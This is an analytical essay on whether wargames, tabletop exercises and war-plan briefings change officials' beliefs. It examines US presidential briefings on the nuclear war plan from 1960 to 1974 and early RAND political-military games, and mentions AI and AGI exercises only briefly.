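# Wargames and tabletop exercises as a way for officials to learn about nuclear and AI risk

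## What these exercises are and what would count as learning

A wargame is an exercise in which people make decisions for opposing sides and each side's moves affect what happens next. The modern form dates from the 1820s, when two Prussian officers, von Reiswitz and his son, wrote instructions for a *Kriegsspiel* ("war game") and the chief of the Prussian general staff introduced it to the army. Other armed forces soon copied it. Wargames are one kind of rehearsal for events that are rare or have never happened. Since 1960, American officials have rehearsed nuclear war through wargames, command exercises, and briefings on the war plan, which was called the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP) until the early 2000s. Since about 2018, researchers and governments have run similar exercises on advanced AI, including some on artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches or exceeds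 people across most intellectual work.

People usually correct their mistaken beliefs by living through the consequences. No official has fought a nuclear war against an enemy able to retaliate with nuclear weapons, and a crisis between states over advanced AI has almost no precedent, so in both fields exercises have to substitute for experience. It is still unclear whether they do this well enough to change what officials believe and to make governments act sooner than they otherwise would, and the question is harder than enthusiasts for the method tend to admit.

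### Four formats

| Format | Who decides | Is there an opponent? | Who rules on results | Is the ending fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War-plan briefing | Nobody, during the session | Only as the planners describe it | Nobody; the planners worked them out beforehand | Yes |
| Command post exercise | Commanders and staffs, inside an existing plan | Usually a list of scripted events | The control team | Mostly |
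| Tabletop exercise | Participants in assigned roles, by discussion | Often none in person | A facilitator, or the group by agreement | The events usually are, the answers are not |
| Wargame | Players on each side | Yes, a live one | The control team, by rules or judgement | No, if play is free |

In a war-plan briefing, staff officers present the nuclear war plan to a president or senior official, who listens and asks questions but does not play through a scenario. The most similar civilian format in *Exercise Descriptions*, a guide from the US disaster agency FEMA, is the seminar, which introduces participants to existing plans, authorities and procedures.

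NATO (2023) defines a command post exercise as an exercise for commanders, their staffs and the communications within and between headquarters, as distinct from a live exercise with real forces. The simulated events often come from a list. Yates and McDonough's *A More Realistic Command Post Exercise* describes how this works in small units. The organisers write a "master scenario events list", and the control team (the people who run an exercise) sets off the events one by one while the staff carries out its orders. Officers complain about the result, and one complaint in The Strategy Bridge's *Realistic Training* is that the simulated world takes no account of what Blue, the players' own side, decides to do.

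A tabletop exercise is a discussion in which participants take assigned roles and respond to a scenario. In the simplest kind, the scenario does not change while the group works through a list of problems. In more advanced kinds, a facilitator introduces new messages written beforehand and adapts the scenario to the group's decisions. FEMA lists "changes in perceptions" among the aims of a tabletop, so an organiser may set out to change participants' beliefs.

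A wargame adds an adversary who can think. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) describes a wargame as an exercise in which the players' decisions affect the outcome and sequence of events, and are affected by them. The ministry preferred this wording to a NATO definition that mentioned rules, data and procedures but left out the players. Blue plays against Red, the adversary, and the control team decides the outcome when their moves conflict. It can use fixed tables, its own professional judgement, tables it is free to overrule, or agreement with the players. Wargamers call it free play when the participants' choices, rather than a script, determine the course of events. Even then the control team has considerable power, and the ministry advises umpires to use a light touch because they can easily become the "dominant player".

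An exercise's title is a poor guide to which of these an official attended. *The Analysis-Led Wargaming Framework*, a booklet from the Defence Experimentation and Wargaming Hub, a British military unit that opened in 2024, places facilitated discussion, tabletop, "enhanced" tabletop and adversarial wargame on one spectrum. *Why Wargaming Works* (Perla and McGrady, 2011), a widely read article by two Center for Naval Analyses analysts, treats the tabletop as a type of game. Rex Brynen, a McGill University professor whom the UK Ministry of Defence quotes, is stricter and excludes structured discussions that have "no causal interactivity, adversarial play, or temporal consequences to actions". His test is more useful for judging what a participant could have learned, as a small invented crisis shows.

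Red troops seize a port belonging to a small ally of Blue. On the third day, Red moves nuclear missiles towards the border, and one of Blue's advisers proposes exploding one small weapon over an empty Red airfield to frighten Red into stopping.

In a briefing, Blue's president asks the planners whether she can do this. She may find that the plan contains no limited nuclear options (plans to use a few weapons instead of launching a massive strike), that the smallest attack available would kill millions of people, and that she would have minutes to choose. She may well not have known these facts about her own government. She hears only an assumption, made by whoever wrote the plan, about what Red would do next.

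In a command post exercise, the order to fire goes out at nine o'clock. One headquarters cannot authenticate it, and another authenticates it forty minutes late. Red, the adversary, retaliates at eleven because the exercise's list of scripted events says so, and would do the same if the president had done nothing. Her staff therefore learn nothing about Red, though they learn a lot about codes, telephones and each other.

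In a tabletop exercise, the foreign minister and the defence minister discover that one of them regards the explosion as a warning and the other as an act of war. They also discover that nobody has consulted the ally and that each had assumed the other would telephone Red's leader. They learn where their colleagues stand and which jobs nobody owns, which is useful. But they have only discussed how Red would react, and the most senior person's view probably prevailed.

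In a wargame, real people play the adversary. Suppose Blue detonates a nuclear weapon over Red's territory as a signal. The Red players, in another room, hear about the detonation but not the reasoning behind it, so they take it for the start of a larger attack and destroy a port. Blue's players have now seen people who were trying to read their signal misunderstand it, though they had thought it unmistakable. It is less clear how much they should conclude from this. The Red players are quite likely Blue's own officials, playing Red as they imagine it, and another group on another day might have backed down. As the UK Ministry of Defence cautions, a wargame can show that an outcome is plausible but not that it is probable, and a single run easily yields false lessons. The player acting as Blue's president has good reason to stop assuming that Red would never respond this way, but no comparable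 reason to expect that it will.

### What counts as learning

Scholars of foreign policy use "learning" in several senses. Tetlock, in *Learning in U.S. and Soviet Foreign Policy*, set out five, some of them incompatible, which range from the content of a leader's beliefs to the efficiency of policy. The political scientist Jack Levy, in *Learning and foreign policy* (1994), defines learning as "a change of beliefs (or the degree of confidence in one's beliefs)" that comes from observing and interpreting experience. His definition also includes new beliefs, skills or procedures acquired in the same way.

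Several things follow from this. An official who goes into a game certain that a limited strike would end a war, and comes out merely inclined to think so, has learned something even though he would still give the same advice. An official who found the day gripping, or who agreed warmly with a message he already believed, has not. (A staff that gets faster at authenticating orders has also learned, on Levy's wording, but that is a skill. The dispute over these exercises is mostly about beliefs.)

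The new belief does not have to be true, either. Levy lists five leaders (Truman over Korea, Eden over Suez, Kennedy in the Cuban missile crisis, Johnson over Vietnam and Bush in the Persian Gulf) who invoked the "lessons of Munich", the 1938 agreement that let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. Suez and Vietnam turned out badly, and some of these men may have cited Munich to defend a choice they had already made. Such a permissive definition is useful for nuclear war, because nobody can check whether a limited exchange would stay limited, so a test of correct beliefs would be impossible to apply. But the definition also means that an official misled by a badly built game counts as having learned.

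Changing an official's mind is also different from changing a government. In *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, an article in the US Army War College's online journal, War Room, Frank Jones argues that the most profound learning happens in individuals, and that an organisation's habits change only if people in authority push for it. The organisational theorists Argyris and Schon, in *What Is an Organization That It May Learn?*, describe understandings that only a few "carriers" hold and that are lost when those people leave. *Understanding Organizations as Learning Systems*, which reports research on companies, similarly defines organisational learning as what remains when the individuals change. Senior officials in a democracy change often. If a briefing horrifies a president but he leaves office without changing the war plan, he has learned and his government has not. A government can also change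 its plans without anyone in charge changing their mind, as when new weapons or a smaller budget force planners to rewrite them.

### Two expectations

Perla and McGrady make the best-known case that people learn things from playing games that they cannot learn from reports. A reader can set aside a report or a novel as someone else's story, but a player has to act in front of colleagues and deal with the results. Perla and McGrady argue that players suspend disbelief twice, first when they take on their roles and again when they use those roles to build the story themselves. Players then carry the feelings that went with their decisions back into the real world. Perla and McGrady think games are most useful for disasters that look too unlikely to be worth preparing for, because people who are only briefed on such an event can easily dwell on its low probability, while players have to face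 its consequences.

Perla and McGrady's evidence from psychology is thin. In the main experiment they cite, students read either a plain account of how George Washington became president or one that made his election seem in doubt. Those who read the suspenseful version took longer to confirm that he had been the first president. Perla and McGrady concede that this "doesn't prove much", and the experiment involved reading rather than playing a game. They also warn that designers can use the same power to leave players with false beliefs and, if they are right, the vividness of a lesson is not evidence that it is sound.

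The rival expectation is that players come away with ideas that they or the sponsor already held. The sponsor, which pays for the exercise, sets its question. Designers then choose a starting point, which may leave players few options, and the control team decides which moves work. Red, the adversary team, usually consists of Blue's compatriots, and Perla and McGrady themselves describe even expert Red teams as slaves to their own worldviews. People who give two days to a game about nuclear war or AI are also probably more worried about it than colleagues who declined. All of this can happen without bad faith, but *Shall We Play a Game?* (2023), a primer from Stanford's Hoover Institution, reports that organisations have also changed rules to influence outcomes and leaked results that helped their cause. It adds that senior decision-makers often rely on lessons from games they once played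 in, so a slanted game can go on having effects for years.

A story in the UK Ministry of Defence's handbook counts against the sceptics, because in it a game changed its sponsor's mind. At the end of the Cold War, FMC Corporation, an American maker of armoured vehicles, commissioned a game to assess a merger with a division of General Dynamics, which FMC's managers had been discussing for over two years. The players concluded that FMC should merge with a different company. FMC's head rejected this and had the game replayed several times on different assumptions, but the outcome was the same each time. He eventually gave way and asked why nobody had told him the plan was so dumb. An employee answered, "Because it was your idea, boss". The reply suggests that his staff had doubted the merger all along. If so, the head learned something from the game, but its main effect on his staff was to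 make it safer to tell him what they already thought.

Both expectations can be true of the same exercise. A player may leave with a belief that is new to him but that the sponsor held from the start.

### Four questions, and the evidence that could answer them

To tell these apart in any given case, one has to ask:

- What did the officials believe before?
- What changed?
- What else could explain the change?
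- How long did policy take to move?

President Clinton's alarm about biological terrorism in 1998 shows why all four are necessary. Perla and McGrady, drawing on the journalists Tom Mangold and Jeff Goldberg, relate that official sources had made less impression on him than Richard Preston's thriller *The Cobra Event*, which worried him enough that he asked intelligence experts whether it was credible. At about the same time, in March, the White House ran a wargame on biological terrorism. A special cabinet meeting followed only weeks later, on 10 April, and Clinton then asked Congress for another $294 million for counterterrorism. But there is at least one other strong explanation for his response, the novel, and Perla and McGrady give it most of the credit, so playing a game may not be essential to producing this effect.

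The evidence on such questions varies greatly in quality, and organisers' claims are among the weakest. The Defence Experimentation and Wargaming Hub states that its work "directly" informed Britain's Strategic Defence Review. That may be true, but outsiders cannot tell what the review would have said without it. Advocates' histories are similarly weak. The UK Ministry of Defence credits a 1905 British Army wargame with several results, including the Entente Cordiale between Britain and France, which the two governments had already signed in April 1904.

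Memoirs and later recollections are somewhat better, because the witness was there and can report a private change of mind. They are still weak evidence of what he believed beforehand, since people tend to remember their old views as closer to their present ones than they were. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the American fleet in the Pacific, told the Naval War College in 1950 that, because of its games, nothing in the war with Japan had come as a surprise except the kamikaze attacks. He was speaking five years after the war, to the institution that had run the games. War Room (2026) still cites his recollection as historical evidence.

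Records made at the time, such as minutes, diaries and cables, are not distorted by memory. After-action reports, the organisers' written accounts of an exercise and its findings, avoid this problem too, but organisers have an interest in reporting success. Governments also keep the best of these records secret. The Defense Department censored its report on Proud Prophet, a 1983 nuclear wargame, so heavily before releasing it that War Room had to rely mainly on later accounts.

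Before-and-after measures ask participants the same questions before and after an exercise. This records what people said they believed beforehand, which a memoir cannot do. But it doesn't show why their answers changed, and participants may give the answers they think the organisers want. A comparison group deals with much of this. If some people play while similar people read the same material, a difference between the groups is hard to attribute to the material, so the comparison tests the claim that play does something reports cannot. Heads of government won't be randomly assigned to such groups, so this evidence comes from students, experts and middle-ranking officers, and applying it to heads of government means assuming they would respond in similar ways.

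Later conduct is the strongest evidence that an official's belief changed, such as the order he gives in the next crisis, the plan he has rewritten, or the money he moves to his own disadvantage. What he says at the end of an absorbing day is weaker evidence, because people often don't act on such statements. But conduct has many causes, so a comparison group is better for showing whether the exercise caused the change. Later conduct is most convincing when a record from before the exercise shows that the official had intended to do something else.

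## Briefing presidents on the nuclear war plan, 1960 to 1974

Dwight Eisenhower, John Kennedy and Richard Nixon each learned in office what the United States would do in a nuclear war. The government has since released enough papers to date most of what they heard, the questions they or their aides asked afterwards, and the changes to the plan. Historians can use these dates to check the common story that a president heard the plan, recoiled and ordered a better one, which can be true only if the orders came after the briefing.

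### What SIOP-62 would have done

Until 1960 the Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's long-range bombers and missiles, made its own nuclear plan, and the commanders in Europe, the Atlantic and the Pacific made theirs. These plans often had the same targets. In August 1960 Eisenhower approved a single plan, and a joint staff at the Strategic Air Command's headquarters in Nebraska wrote it that autumn. The plan, named SIOP-62 after the 1962 fiscal year, took effect in April 1961. *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr, 2004), a collection of declassified papers, describes it as a massive attack on the Soviet Union, China and their allies. A president could order the attack in retaliation, or pre-emptively if he had warning that a Soviet attack was coming.

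*The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's script for Kennedy's briefing, describes how the planners cut more than 80,000 possible targets to 3,729 installations. Because one weapon could destroy several neighbouring installations, 1,060 aim points covered them all. Some 800 of the aim points were military, and about 150 were in urban and industrial areas.

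Most aim points would receive several weapons, since the planners expected many to break down or be stopped by Soviet defences. Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist on Kennedy's staff, set out the odds in a White House memorandum, *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961). On average, a weapon had a 57% chance of exploding on its target. If weapons succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one explodes there is 81% with two weapons and 92% with three. The planners' average was 87%, and the full force carried about three weapons for every aim point. But if few weapons failed, two or three would hit the same place.

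The planners also required a high level of destruction. In February 1961 a visitor asked how many weapons they would assign to a city like Hiroshima or Nagasaki. They said three, each of 80 kilotons, although a single 22-kiloton bomb had wrecked Nagasaki. In assessing damage, they counted only blast, not fire or radiation, and gave no credit for weapons that missed. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, objected that misses would still "kill a lot of Russians and Chinese".

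The declassified counts of the force differ:

| Paper | Weapons on the alert force | Weapons in the full force | Aim points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military cable, April 1961, in Burr | 1,706 | 3,240 | 1,060 |
| Kaysen's White House memorandum, 5 September 1961 | 1,447 | 3,423 | 1,077 |
| Kennedy's briefing by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, 13 September 1961 | 1,685 | 3,267 | 1,060 |

The alert force was the part that could take off or fire within about 15 minutes, and the rest needed hours of preparation. William Burr's *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (2007) reports that an official Air Force history gives yet another total, 1,043 aim points. The planners revised SIOP-62 almost constantly, which likely explains the differences. Kaysen was probably working from an early version, since his weapon counts are close to those that Admiral Harry Felt, the Pacific commander, cited in January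 1961.

Estimates of deaths differ more. The journalist Fred Kaplan read Navy files in 1981, before the Navy closed them again, and found that the planners expected the alert force to kill 175 million Russians and Chinese and the full force 285 million. Kaysen wrote that the full force would kill 54% of the Soviet population, and his table lists casualties of 16% for China. Together, that was roughly 220 million people at the time. He counted only the first 72 hours, which may explain part of the gap. He also listed up to 4 million casualties in Eastern Europe, and at least 16 million in the United States from Soviet attacks. The planners probably underestimated deaths, because they paid so little attention to fire.

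### Eisenhower and Kistiakowsky

This kind of plan alarmed Eisenhower before SIOP-62 existed. In November 1958 a committee that estimated the results of nuclear war briefed him on a retaliatory attack with one weapon for every Soviet city of more than 25,000 people. He replied that there was a limit to the devastation people could endure, and asked for a study of alternatives. The study recommended an "optimum mix" of military and urban targets. George Kistiakowsky, his science adviser, calculated from it that the United States would have to kill over a third of the Soviet population and about 100 million Chinese. Eisenhower expressed concern about overkill when he discussed the study on 12 February 1960, but then approved it as the basis for planning. The planners who wrote SIOP-62 later cited that decision to justify their work.

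In November 1960 Eisenhower sent Kistiakowsky to Nebraska to look at the nuclear war plan. General Thomas Power, who headed both the Strategic Air Command and the joint planning staff, cooperated only because Kistiakowsky carried a letter from the president. Kistiakowsky concluded that the damage standards probably led to overkill and inflated the demand for weapons. He doubted that a pre-emptive attack needed the follow-on force at all, given what the alert force alone would destroy. But he also thought the plan was the best anyone could have expected in the circumstances, and advised putting it into effect.

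He briefed Eisenhower at the end of November. Afterwards, Eisenhower's naval aide told Admiral Burke by telephone that the president had told him the plan frightened "the devil out of me". The historian David Rosenberg cited a record of that call in 1983, but by 1997 it had gone missing from the Navy's archive, so nobody can now check it. The remark is believable because it agrees with what Eisenhower had said in 1958 and the previous February, but that also makes it poor evidence that the briefing changed his mind. At most, the briefing made him surer of what he already thought. He did now want to cut the plan down to what deterrence required.

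The secretary of defense, Thomas Gates, and the Joint Chiefs still approved SIOP-62 in early December, within days of Kistiakowsky's report to the president. Eisenhower sent the report to Gates, who passed it to the Joint Chiefs on 20 January 1961, as Eisenhower was leaving office.

### What Kennedy heard and what he asked

General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, briefed Kennedy on the plan during the Berlin crisis, when the Soviet Union was threatening Western access to the city and East Germany had just built the Wall. The paper is dated 13 September 1961, but a memorandum written the following week dates the briefing to "last Thursday", the 14th.

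Lemnitzer told Kennedy that SIOP-62 had 14 options. (Other papers give 16.) They set out how many weapons would be ready after a given number of hours, so an option with more preparation time was mostly a larger version of the same attack. Kennedy could hold back strikes on Eastern European countries, except on their air defences. He could in principle also spare cities, because he could control the forces after ordering an attack, but Lemnitzer warned him against it. He said that the planners had designed SIOP-62 "for execution as a whole", and that bombers held back might not survive to be used later. He added that the Soviets might not notice that their cities had been spared, and that fallout would kill many millions of people anyway. He also expected some Soviet weapons to reach the United States even if it struck first, but he finished by telling Kennedy that the plan should permit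 the country to "prevail".

The briefing defended the plan as much as it described it. The released script contains no total for expected deaths, but the accompanying charts, which are still secret, may have shown one.

The briefing script does not include Kennedy's reply. Writers often link his nuclear briefings to the remark "And we call ourselves the human race", which his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, recalled long afterwards. The remark does not appear in the script, the written questions that followed it or the surviving note of Kennedy's meeting with General Power the next week. It may well be genuine, but Rusk's later memory of it cannot show what Kennedy concluded on the day of the briefing.

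There is better evidence of what Kennedy thought beforehand. On 27 July, seven weeks before he heard the plan, he met the Joint Chiefs. According to an aide's note of the meeting, published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Volume VIII, National Security Policy*, Kennedy said the critical point was to be able to use nuclear weapons at a crucial moment before the other side did. He asked whether he could make that decision without the enemy finding out, so he was already considering whether a first strike could achieve surprise.

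His staff were working on the same problem. Kaysen finished his memorandum to General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser, on 5 September, eight days before the briefing. He asked whether the president would really order an attack that killed half the Soviet population if the Soviets had thrown back three American divisions trying to reach Berlin. He also worried about false alarms. If bombers flew towards the Soviet Union for six hours before the president recalled them, they would need about eight hours on the ground after returning. Commanders who knew this might be reluctant to admit that an alarm was false.

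Kaysen's alternative was a small surprise attack. He counted 88 essential aim points:

- 46 bomber bases
- 26 staging bases, from which bombers would refuel or regroup
- 16 aim points at long-range missile sites

Bombers could hit the staging bases an hour later, which left 62 targets for the first wave. Some were close enough together for 21 bombers to hit two each, so 41 bombers would be enough. Kaysen allowed for losing a quarter of them on the way and planned for 55, all flying low to avoid radar. He thought Soviet deaths from the first raid might be under a million. The United States would hold most of its force in reserve and tell the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that his cities were safe as long as he left American ones alone.

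He admitted that almost every number was uncertain, and that a few large Soviet weapons on New York and Chicago could kill 5 to 13 million Americans. The plan called for the United States to start a nuclear war, though it would still have killed far fewer people than SIOP-62.

On 19 September General Taylor, Kennedy's adviser, forwarded eight questions for General Power, who was due to see the president the next day (*Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to Gen. Lemnitzer, September 19*). One was whether including the missiles that threatened Europe among the first attack's targets would spoil the surprise. Others were whether the president could stop an attack if the enemy surrendered, whether anyone could hold back the remaining weapons assigned to a target once the first had destroyed it, and what would happen after a false alarm.

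These questions are the best surviving evidence of Kennedy's response, but they are not quite his own words. Taylor sent them to Kennedy as questions he "may wish to ask", and several closely follow Kaysen's memorandum, which Taylor summarised for him the same day. They do show that within a week of the briefing the White House was asking how to make the plan controllable and how to strike first with it.

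If Power answered the questions, his answers have not survived. According to William Burr's *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (2001), the short record of the meeting barely addresses them. Power disputed the latest estimate that the Soviets had only about 20 launch pads for long-range missiles, and he advised striking first if nuclear war became inevitable. Lemnitzer replied to the criticisms in writing on 11 October. He called SIOP-62 far better than anything before it and said its successor, SIOP-63, which was already being developed, would be more flexible.

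### Who had already ordered SIOP-63

Work on SIOP-63 had begun months before Kennedy's briefing. Robert McNamara, his secretary of defense, visited the planners in Nebraska on 4 February 1961, two weeks after taking office. Two accounts of the visit survive, both written on 6 February. The Navy's representative thought McNamara knew little about the effects of nuclear weapons but asked penetrating questions about probability. McNamara realised that if the planners sent four weapons to make sure one went off, several probably would, and he said the fallout could be "fantastic". He also learned how much the plan depended on the planners' goal of a 90% chance of severe damage. Herbert York, the Pentagon's research director, told him that accepting 70% would halve the force required, while demanding 99% would double it.

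In March McNamara told the Joint Chiefs to review how the planning staff worked, according to an official history obtained by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington. On 5 May he asked them about building multiple options into the plan. General Lemnitzer replied in *Memorandum from Gen. Lemnitzer to McNamara, June 15* that the Chiefs shared some of his aims but had serious reservations, and that SIOP-63 was the earliest plan that could include new options. On 18 August the Chiefs sent McNamara draft guidance for SIOP-63. They disagreed on some points, but all accepted that a president should be able to hold back attacks on China, on the Soviet satellite states and on government centres. McNamara replied on 25 August, nearly three weeks before Kennedy's briefing.

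So the briefing did not cause SIOP-63. The script suggests this, because parts of it come almost word for word from Lemnitzer's June reply to Secretary of Defense McNamara, including the claim that an all-out Soviet attack would impose an "overriding requirement for simplicity". Lemnitzer was giving the president the Joint Chiefs' side of an argument they were already having with McNamara.

The briefing may have strengthened Kennedy's support for McNamara. The Joint Chiefs issued the final guidance on 27 October, after a redraft written largely by Alain Enthoven, one of McNamara's civilian analysts, and Kennedy's interest could have helped with that last stage. But none of the published papers show him ordering a change to the guidance, and the August draft already included the withholding options that his questions raised.

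McNamara's own briefing in February is a more plausible cause, since his instructions followed it within weeks, but other people had reached the same conclusions independently. The heads of the Army and the Marine Corps, the Navy's Burke and several regional commanders had all criticised the plan in writing during the winter. General David Shoup of the Marines objected that it treated all communist countries alike, whether or not they were fighting the United States. These officers had institutional reasons to resist the Air Force's control of planning, though their criticisms could still be right. McNamara probably learned from the briefing why the plan was so destructive, but the idea of sparing cities was already available to him. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, had helped to develop it.

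SIOP-63 took effect on 1 August 1962. It separated attacks on nuclear forces, other military targets and cities, and combined them into five options. The planners who wrote it pointed out that nobody could know whether the Soviets would spare American cities in return, and that the communications needed for a selective war would probably not survive the start of one. The options were also still enormous, and an insider later called them "five choices for massive retaliation". Kennedy received a briefing on the new plan on 14 September 1962, as the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records, but the briefing materials have not been found. In November the Joint Chiefs described their changes for the next version as minor, and the basic structure lasted until the mid-1970s.

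### Nixon, Kissinger and five very large options

Nixon heard the plan on 27 January 1969, a week after his inauguration. He had lunch at the Pentagon with his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, and the secretary of defense, Melvin Laird, and then a colonel from the Joint Staff took them through SIOP-4, a revised descendant of SIOP-63. William Burr (2005), in *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People*, gives the choices as they stood in 1971:

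| Attack | Targets | Weapons | Installations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-emptive | Nuclear forces outside cities, and the main control centres | 3,200 | 1,700 |
| Pre-emptive | The same, plus other military targets outside cities | 3,500 | 2,200 |
| Pre-emptive | All of these, plus cities and industry | 4,200 | 6,500 |
| Retaliatory | All of these, including cities and industry | 4,000 | 6,400 |
| Retaliatory | Nuclear and other military targets outside cities | 3,200 | 2,100 |

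A president could also exempt whole countries, or the command centres in Moscow and Beijing, from attack. But ten years after critics began complaining about SIOP-62, the smallest attack available still used about as many weapons as all of SIOP-62. In early 1969, staff estimated that American retaliation would kill about 90 million people in the Soviet Union.

Burr writes that the briefing startled both men, partly because they couldn't imagine using any of these attacks in a crisis. The clearest record of Nixon's own feelings comes from 11 May, when he flew back from Florida in the airborne command post, a converted airliner from which a president could direct a war. On board, he took part in a test exercise that probably rehearsed the SIOP options. His chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, wrote in his diary that it was "pretty scary". Nixon asked many questions about how many people the attacks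 would kill, and Haldeman thought he was plainly worried about the "lightly tossed about millions of deaths". The diary is the best evidence of presidential shock from the whole period, because Haldeman was there and wrote before anyone had used the day to support a policy argument.

Kissinger drew the policy conclusion, though he had reached much of it before taking the job. *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy*, the 1957 book that made his name, argued that the United States should prepare to fight limited nuclear wars, though he later put more weight on conventional forces. Less than three weeks after the briefing, he told the National Security Council that the superpowers might avoid all-out attacks by resorting to "smaller packages". RAND and the Air Force had also been studying small nuclear strikes. Kissinger already had the idea, but the briefing seems to have made the problem urgent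 for him, and he now had the authority to act on it.

The military staff resisted changing the SIOP. In 1969 the Joint Chiefs reported that the plan was fine as it was and that changes would weaken it. Kissinger, the president's adviser, wrote "What does this mean?" on Laird's covering note. When Kissinger went to Nebraska for more briefings in March 1970, General Bruce Holloway, who now led the Strategic Air Command, cabled Washington that they had gone well and that his staff had deliberately not discussed certain aspects of the plan. Kissinger came away sceptical about supposedly limited options that involved an "enormous number of missiles".

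Obstruction caused only some of the delay. Kissinger's request for a study in July 1969 did not mention the SIOP by name, and the resulting study was discouraging. According to a later official history, it found that American command centres could execute a prepared attack but were not durable or capable enough to run a limited nuclear war. When Kissinger proposed a review of the SIOP in July 1970, Nixon showed little enthusiasm. Progress came only after Laird took an interest. He commissioned an analysis from the Joint Chiefs that August, and in early 1972 he set up a panel under the Pentagon's research director, John Foster, which proposed limited, selective and major attacks. As late as April 1973, General John Meyer, Holloway's successor, said that designing limited options would require a presidential directive, which Nixon had still not issued four years after the briefing.

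Nixon signed National Security Decision Memorandum 242 on 17 January 1974, almost five years after his briefing on the war plan. It ordered a wide range of limited options, meant to show an enemy that the situation was serious and that the United States wanted to exercise restraint. The new SIOP did not take effect until early 1976, and genuinely limited options became available only in the late 1970s and early 1980s, around the time of Ronald Reagan's first full briefing.

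Five years is therefore a generous estimate of how quickly the government learned, if a president signing a directive counts as learning. It is also doubtful that the briefing was still the reason for the directive by then. In August 1973 Kissinger described a newer worry, that growing Soviet power and American troubles at home might tempt someone to "take a run at us". Soviet nuclear forces had grown a great deal since 1969, and that alone could have led Washington to seek smaller options.

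McNamara got a revised plan into force eighteen months after his first visit to Nebraska. His task was easier than Nixon's, since he was mostly dividing one huge attack into several large ones, but he also gave orders within weeks and kept asking for results. Nixon was visibly more disturbed, yet for years he asked for less. In this small sample, whether an official kept pressing was a better guide to how soon policy changed than how shaken he was.

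### Whether limited options were the right lesson

The people who changed the plan wanted nuclear weapons that a president might use. Kaysen wanted a smaller first strike, McNamara wanted to fight without hitting cities, and Kissinger wanted threats that an enemy would believe. None of them saw the expected deaths as a reason to plan never to use the weapons.

The presidents fit this description less well. Eisenhower wanted fewer weapons and fewer targets. Burr judges that Kennedy, though he knew of the first-strike plan, was more interested in avoiding nuclear war. By early autumn he and Khrushchev were exchanging private letters in search of a settlement over Berlin, though no published paper connects the letters to the briefing. Nixon worried about the deaths and then left the matter largely to others. It looks as though much of the alarm came from the presidents but the lesson came from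 their advisers, several of whom had reached it before the president was briefed. Kaysen wrote before the briefing, Taylor wrote Kennedy's questions for him, and Kissinger's staff prepared the 1970 report in which Nixon asked whether a president should have no choice but the "mass destruction of enemy civilians".

There were still reasons to want smaller nuclear options. Under SIOP-62, a president who faced a small attack, or a defeat in Berlin, could either do very little with nuclear weapons or kill hundreds of millions of people, many of them in countries that might not be in the war. Kissinger argued in 1972 that a president in that position might be paralysed, and in August 1973 he called it the "height of immorality" to have only the option of killing 80 million people. An enemy might also doubt that any president would carry out such a threat, which would make it a weaker deterrent.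 If deterrence failed, small strikes offered some chance of stopping the war early. General Richard Yudkin of the Air Force conceded in 1969 that the first nuclear explosions would increase the pressure for an all-out attack, but he believed the pressure against one would remain stronger on both sides, since each would still have nearly everything to lose.

Limited nuclear options work only if the enemy recognises a strike as limited and chooses to respond in kind, and many people inside the government doubted that the Soviets would. General Meyer thought they were unlikely to see an attack of more than a few missiles as limited, particularly in a crisis. William Colby, the director of the CIA, warned that the Soviets could escalate through misunderstanding. In December 1973 members of the State Department's planning staff sent Kissinger a paper arguing that the new policy might weaken deterrence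 and make leaders overconfident that they could control escalation. If a president believes he can fight a small nuclear war, he may be more willing to start one. Kissinger wrote on the paper, "Good paper though I disagree with much of it."

The briefings convincingly showed presidents that their own war plan left them no tolerable choice, so Kissinger had good reason to want alternatives. But he also believed that the Soviets would "be looking for excuses not to escalate", and he could not have learned that from a war-plan briefing, because nobody in the room was playing the Soviet side. Nixon's directive ordered the CIA to assess how Moscow and Beijing would react. In August 1974, seven months after Nixon signed it, the agency reported that Soviet planners would probably continue to emphasise massive strikes and were less likely to adopt limited ones for a war between the two homelands.

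## Political-military games from RAND to the Pentagon, 1955 to 1970

In the mid-1950s the RAND Corporation's mathematics and social science divisions each built a "Cold War Game". Unlike a president being briefed on a war plan, the players faced opponents, who acted for rival governments. Emery's *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) reconstructs both games from RAND's archives. The mathematicians wanted results they could use in game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, so they greatly simplified the world. Their players used nuclear weapons repeatedly. In one run the United States and the Soviet Union opened with hydrogen bombs, and a third player, acting for the Middle East, then occupied both. The social scientists responded with a game that had much more political detail and freer play, and its players never used nuclear weapons.

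W. P. Davison wrote that players in the social scientists' game acquired "a sense of crushing responsibility". People who had called for bold policies in print or in the classroom became as cautious as the leaders they had criticised, and Davison thought they judged real foreign policy differently afterwards. This claim of belief change rests on his impression rather than on measurement. Emery argues that realism explains the difference between the two games, because it made players feel the weight of their decisions. That may be right, but the games differed in their players as well as their design, so the contrast may partly reflect differences between mathematicians and social scientists.

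The mathematicians never managed to turn human behaviour into usable numbers, and their game died out. The other game spread to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Lincoln Bloomfield began running similar games in 1958, and to the State Department. In 1960 Bloomfield, his colleague Max Millikan and the Harvard economist Thomas Schelling designed a version about an imaginary crisis in the Middle East, which RAND then adapted to Berlin. By 1964 the Joint Chiefs of Staff had their own Joint War Games Agency.

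*Proposed Game on the Berlin Situation* (Nitze, 1961), a Pentagon invitation to one of these games, describes the procedure step by step. Two teams of about four people each, Red and Blue, act for the Soviet and American governments. Both start from a crisis scenario in which some military step is imminent. Each team then writes a "strategy" that sets out its immediate move, the moves it expects from the other side, and its response to each. Suppose Blue writes that it will send a convoy to Berlin and halt if Red blocks the road, and Red writes that it will block the road and surround any convoy that halts. The control team can work out several days of events from those two papers.

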